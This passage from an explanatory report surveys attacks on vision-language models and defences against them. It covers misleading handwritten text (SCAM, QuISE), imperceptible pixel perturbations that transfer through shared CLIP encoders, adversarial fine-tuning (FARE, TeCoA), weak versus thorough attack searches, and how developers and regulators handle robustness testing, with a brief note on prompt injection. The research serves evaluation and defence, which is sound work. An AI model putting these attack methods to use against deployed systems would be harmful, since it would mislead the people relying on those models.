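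Some models may be unaffected by misleading words only because they can't read them. Six dual encoders trained on the smallest version of the same web collection scored between 72% and 77% both with and without the handwriting. Their accuracy didn't drop, but they misidentified the object in about a quarter of two-way choices. The average drop of 26 points includes these models, so it understates the effect on dual encoders that people would use.

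Larger dual encoders were no more robust than smaller ones. For generative models, Westerhoff and colleagues say that larger language models reduce the effect of misleading text. All the LLaVA models they tested use the CLIP encoder in the table's second row, which scored 33.85% on its own, but LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 84.85%. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because the 13B LLaVA model did no better than the 7B one, and Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71.01%.

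Replacing the encoder didn't help in a small trial. The new encoder scored 74.76% on SCAM by itself, but a LLaVA model trained with it scored 45.48%, while the original model scored 54.69%. The new model also did worse on images without any writing, and the researchers hadn't tuned its training, so a better encoder might still help. Telling models in the question not to be fooled by typographic attacks also made little difference.

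Changing how the encoder handles writing looks more promising. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites work that traces the problem to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. Attention heads pass information between parts of the image, and these pass information about writing to the summary token. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues found such heads and reduced their influence without retraining the model. They report substantial gains for CLIP and several generative VLMs. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), an image encoder that accepts written instructions became more robust when instructed to ignore text.

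### Misleading text in 2026

More recent open models are still vulnerable. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B on 600 image-question pairs, drawn equally from SCAM and two other tests, SceneTAP and SELF. Misleading text lowered average accuracy from 88.92% to 57.08%. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the text's appearance raised accuracy only to 64.64%, while removing or changing its meaning raised it to 86.57%. The models were therefore responding mainly to what the words meant.

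The loss in accuracy seems to depend heavily on how well the misleading text suits the question. In a larger sample from SCAM and SceneTAP alone, replacing that text with irrelevant words raised the two models' accuracy by only 8.4 and 6.0 points, which brought it close to their accuracy on clean images. Most of the 32-point loss in the smaller sample therefore probably came from SELF, where a generative VLM wrote the misleading text to suit the picture. If so, an attacker could lower accuracy more than SCAM's unrelated words do.

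QuISE is a defence that works without access to the model's internals. It finds text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, each with different irrelevant words in place of that text. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's original answer, which protects answers that depend on reading a sign or a chart. Across four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors that the text had caused. It also turned 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the text into wrong ones. The misleading text came from tests that predate QuISE, so these rates don't show how well QuISE would work against text designed to defeat it.

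*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests newer models, but the available figures are for misleading speech added to videos. On one test, the speech misled Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 0.15% of questions about the picture and 1.67% of questions about the sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an older and smaller model, the figures were 24.27% and 34.93%. Newer models can still be vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 23.49% in accuracy in another part of the study.

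### Changes too small to notice

Anyone can see a sticky note. Most research on adversarial perturbations instead limits how much each pixel can change, so that the picture looks the same to a person. The usual limit, ε, is the largest change allowed to any colour value:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_j|x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon$$

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with a limit of 4/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. According to *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), changes within 2/255 are completely imperceptible, but a user who looked closely might notice changes of 4/255. A 336 × 336 pixel image has 338,688 colour values, so even these small limits allow far too many versions for a tester to check them all.

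Schlarmann and colleagues reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 13 image classification tests from 73.1% to 0.0% using adversarial perturbations limited to 2/255 per pixel. None of the corruptions in VLM-RobustBench lowered accuracy nearly as much, although many of them change the picture far more visibly.

A generative VLM's language model receives the picture only through the image encoder, so a weakness in CLIP's encoder affects every model built on it. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 have different language models but use the same CLIP encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to mislead one model and tested them on the other, scoring the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 on ordinary images to 25.5 on images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on images altered to mislead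 LLaVA. An attacker may therefore not need access to a company's model if the company built it on a public encoder.

### Training the encoder to resist

A shared encoder also means that one repair can help many models. Adversarial fine-tuning continues an encoder's training on images altered to mislead it. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains CLIP to assign such images to the right ImageNet category. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes it as prone to over-fitting, which means that it adapts too closely to its training data. Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses no labels. If φ is the encoder under training and φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, FARE minimises

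$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The new encoder thus learns to give even the worst altered version of an image nearly the same vector that the original CLIP encoder gave the unaltered image. Because the vectors for unaltered images also stay close to CLIP's, a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The fine-tuning takes about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training.

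These are the average accuracies, in percent, on the 13 tests. The number after each method's name is the limit used in training, in units of 1/255.

| | Unaltered images | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE-4 lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 points. FARE-2 lowers it by only six but gives less protection at the larger limit. The drop varies greatly between tests. With FARE-4, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, a set of images of common objects and animals, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT's satellite images.

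One of the 13 tests, PCAM, also inflates FARE-4's average. The task is to decide whether a tissue image shows a tumour, so guessing scores 50%. FARE-4 scored 50.0% on unaltered images and 50.2% at both limits, probably because it gave nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 would each average about 31% at the larger limit.

### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

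In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with eight image encoders. They ran a single search for adversarial perturbations and then a more thorough one, both with a limit of 8/255. The more thorough search changed both the scores and the ranking of the encoders. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four question-answering tests. Both AdvXL encoders learned from altered web images and their captions on a large scale, rather than only in a short fine-tuning stage.

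| Image encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered images | Single search | Thorough search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.55 | 12.48 | 0 |
| FARE-4 | 48.54 | 25.92 | 14.19 |
| AdvXL-H | 44.58 | 25.76 | 21.28 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest of LLaVA also trained on altered images | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

The thorough search reduced plain CLIP's accuracy to zero and put AdvXL-H seven points ahead of FARE-4. With the single search alone, CLIP kept almost a quarter of its accuracy and FARE-4 appeared as robust as AdvXL-H. Even the lower scores are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more damaging changes.

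Sometimes the results show that a search was weak. On TextVQA, one of the four tests, the single search reduced plain CLIP's accuracy to 6.2% at a limit of 4/255, but only to 6.52% at 8/255. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true worst-case accuracy can't be higher at the larger limit. The search at 8/255 must have missed damaging changes.

The best model in the table has ordinary accuracy about five points below CLIP's, and it still loses almost 40% of that accuracy under the thorough search. Malik and colleagues attribute the advantage of the AdvXL encoders to large-scale adversarial training with captions, and argue that large-scale training on images alone isn't enough. But their images-only comparison model is a smaller encoder trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of captions from that of scale. Training LLaVA on altered images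 while keeping the plain CLIP encoder lowered ordinary accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under the thorough search at zero.

An attack can also be weak because it was designed for a different model. Images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo with plain CLIP hardly affected LLaVA with FARE-4, which had a caption score of 108.8. When Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to mislead this version of LLaVA itself, under the same 4/255 limit, the score fell to 40.9.

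Earlier research using weak attacks had found that changing the prompt's wording, for example to warn that the image might be altered, made models more robust. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the thorough search and found only marginal gains for LLaVA with plain CLIP. Adding random noise to the image before the model processes it worked much better, raising accuracy from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders. The noise helped even when the search took it into account, but the researchers caution that it doesn't protect against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

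## What developers, benchmark suites and regulators require

Developers choose which vision test results to publish when they release a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published results for very few of the tests described so far. A developer may have run a test without reporting the result in its launch document.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, includes four tests in which the model works from images. The first three scores are percentages, and the last is on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model.

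| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | find an item in a screenshot | 92.7 | 76.9 | 87.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| BenchCAD | computer-aided design | 95.9 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| OpenScore String Quartets | transcribe sheet music | 0.84 | 0.19 | none |

None of the announcement's results comes from a compositional test, an image-corruption test or a run without the image. The missing image-free baseline matters more for some tests than others. A model can rarely locate a small button without the screenshot, so a blind score on ScreenSpot-Pro would probably be close to zero. The large rise on sheet music, from 0.19 to 0.84, is harder to interpret. Reading a score requires a good deal of binding, because the model must match each note's pitch, length and instrument, but the collection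 of quartets is public and a model may partly remember a well-known piece. Testing the model with the title and no picture would show how much of its result comes from memory.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, lists four tests in its multimodal section: BenchCAD, OSWorld 2.0, Chartography and GDP.pdf. The names of the last two suggest that they concern charts and PDFs. None of the card's headings mentions a compositional or corruption test. The card may still report a no-image baseline, since that wouldn't need its own heading.

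Seven months earlier, the multimodal section of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported MMMU-Pro and two tests on scientific figures and charts, LAB-Bench FigQA and CharXiv Reasoning. The September section includes none of the three, so readers can't use them to compare the two models. Anthropic (2026) corrected the Opus 4.6 MMMU-Pro score from 70.7% to 70.6%. A blind baseline would have been far more informative than this correction, because other models did well on MMMU-Pro without any images.

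Even when OpenAI and Anthropic report the same test, their scores may not be comparable. According to OpenAI's footnotes, the Claude scores on BenchCAD reflect three changes Anthropic made to the test, and Anthropic also modified some tasks and the grading on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's table uses the official OSWorld settings and gives each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI warns that its models may behave slightly differently in its products.

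The November 2026 launches continued this trend. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims improvements in vision. Of the results in The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*, the two most likely to depend on vision are 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 and 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of robot control. A model can improve on either by planning better, without reading images any better. The 89.3% can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% because the two scores come from different versions of OSWorld. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings for computer use, professional outputs and cybersecurity, but none for vision.

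### Related tests in the same documents

Anthropic does test models against hostile input such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page. The September card gives separate results for coding, computer use and browser use, and Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind. Prompt injection resembles a typographic attack because in both cases text in the input misleads the model. But a model that ignores every hidden instruction may still call a clock a taxi because of a sticky note, since the note contains no instruction to ignore.

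Both companies also check for invented information, a problem close to confident answers about missing images. Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", and OpenAI reports that its rate on an internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Neither statement mentions images, so a mirage rate would be a natural addition.

Perception tests are lacking partly because system cards concentrate on severe risks. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's framework for complying with both California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models likewise deals with systemic risk. Mistaking a left lung for a right one falls outside both schemes, although it could matter a great deal in a hospital.

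These documents come from two companies, so they can't establish what is normal across the industry.

### VHELM: robustness as a separate result

Independent suites can report what developers leave out. VHELM, which Lee, Tu and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended Stanford's HELM project from language models to VLMs. Its first version tested 22 models on 21 existing datasets and reported the results separately for nine aspects: visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety.

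VHELM measured robustness by adding typing errors to questions and by using pictures unlike ordinary photographs, such as sketches. The typing errors allow a direct comparison because each altered question has a clean original. Results on the unusual pictures are harder to interpret. A low score on sketches, for example, may be due to the style, or the questions may be harder than those about photographs.

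Compositional reasoning wasn't one of VHELM's nine aspects. VHELM also ranked models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model scores higher than another model. Win rates are useful for choosing between models, but they don't measure how much a change in the input lowers a model's score. If sketches lower every model's score by 20 points, the ranking and the win rates stay the same.

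### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applications. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It applies to the finished system, so it covers a general-purpose VLM when a company builds the model into a high-risk product such as an exam-marking tool.

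The requirements correspond roughly to the tests in earlier sections:

- **Accuracy.** The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must cover robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance.
- **Errors and faults.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Blurred or badly lit images would be an obvious case.
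- **Attacks.** The system must resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, which include adversarial perturbations.

Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it names no benchmark and sets no minimum score. It also does not mention compositional reasoning, so a provider could declare an average accuracy that hides a model's complete failure to tell left from right.

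Technical standards are supposed to set out the requirements in detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Partly because of this delay, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

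The original dates were August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

### Medical images and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that interprets medical images for a stated purpose, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan. Having a stated purpose makes it easier to define a relevant test, which should use images like those the device will receive, from similar patients and equipment.

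In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that developers of AI-enabled devices test them on data that is independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients. It asks for separate results for relevant subgroups, including those defined by patient characteristics, clinical site and equipment, with a measure of statistical uncertainty. It also recommends that developers plan to monitor performance after release, because patients and equipment change. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows companies what reviewers expect in an application.

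An invented example shows why the breakdown matters. Suppose a device detects a disease in 95% of affected patients at three hospitals, each contributing 300 scans, and in 65% at a fourth hospital with 100 scans. The overall rate is

$$\frac{3\times300\times0.95+100\times0.65}{1000}=92\%$$

A company that published only the 92% figure would hide that the device misses more than a third of cases at the fourth hospital. The 65% figure there is based on only 100 scans, so it is uncertain by about nine points either way, but even about 74% would be far below the rate at the other hospitals.

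Testing a device at several sites checks how it handles the distribution shifts that matter to patients, but not whether it needs the image. If every site supplies similar written notes with its scans, a model could do well everywhere by relying on the notes, much as a text-only model outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays. Running the same cases without the scans, or with another patient's scans, would reveal this with little extra work.

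### Should tests be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory tests can point out that a developer is now free to drop a test between one model and the next, change its tasks, or publish an average without the cases in which the model fails. A fixed requirement would give buyers comparable figures and expose weaknesses such as poor binding before a company builds a product that depends on the model.

The main objection is that developers can train models specifically for a fixed public test. NegCLIP's results suggest that training on a test's kind of question can raise the score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Test questions can also enter the training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. According to *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of the card because it couldn't resolve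 its concerns about contamination.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity results, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the models might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the new flaws may be harder to exploit and the two versions may count success differently. But a regulator that required only the older test would not have seen that Astra scored much lower on recent flaws.

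A required test may also measure the wrong thing. A model's success at matching captions about dogs and horses is weak evidence that it can read mammograms, and robustness to fog doesn't matter for a hospital scanner. If a regulator had written an early caption test into law, companies would have had to keep reporting scores that a language model could beat without the images.

These objections are strongest against a required dataset. A regulator could instead require certain comparisons and let the intended use determine the images. Companies would report accuracy with and without the picture, accuracy on the same cases before and after realistic damage to the images, and results on pairs of images that need different answers. The FDA's approach to clinical sites already works somewhat like this. However, scores from companies using different images wouldn't be directly comparable, and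 a company that chose its own images could choose easy ones.

An independent body could hold a secret set of images for each use, which would limit contamination and selective testing. But secrecy makes errors in the test harder to find. Diwan and colleagues could identify the ambiguous items in Winoground only because they could examine all 400. If the body published each set after retiring it, outsiders could at least check past results and correct the next set.
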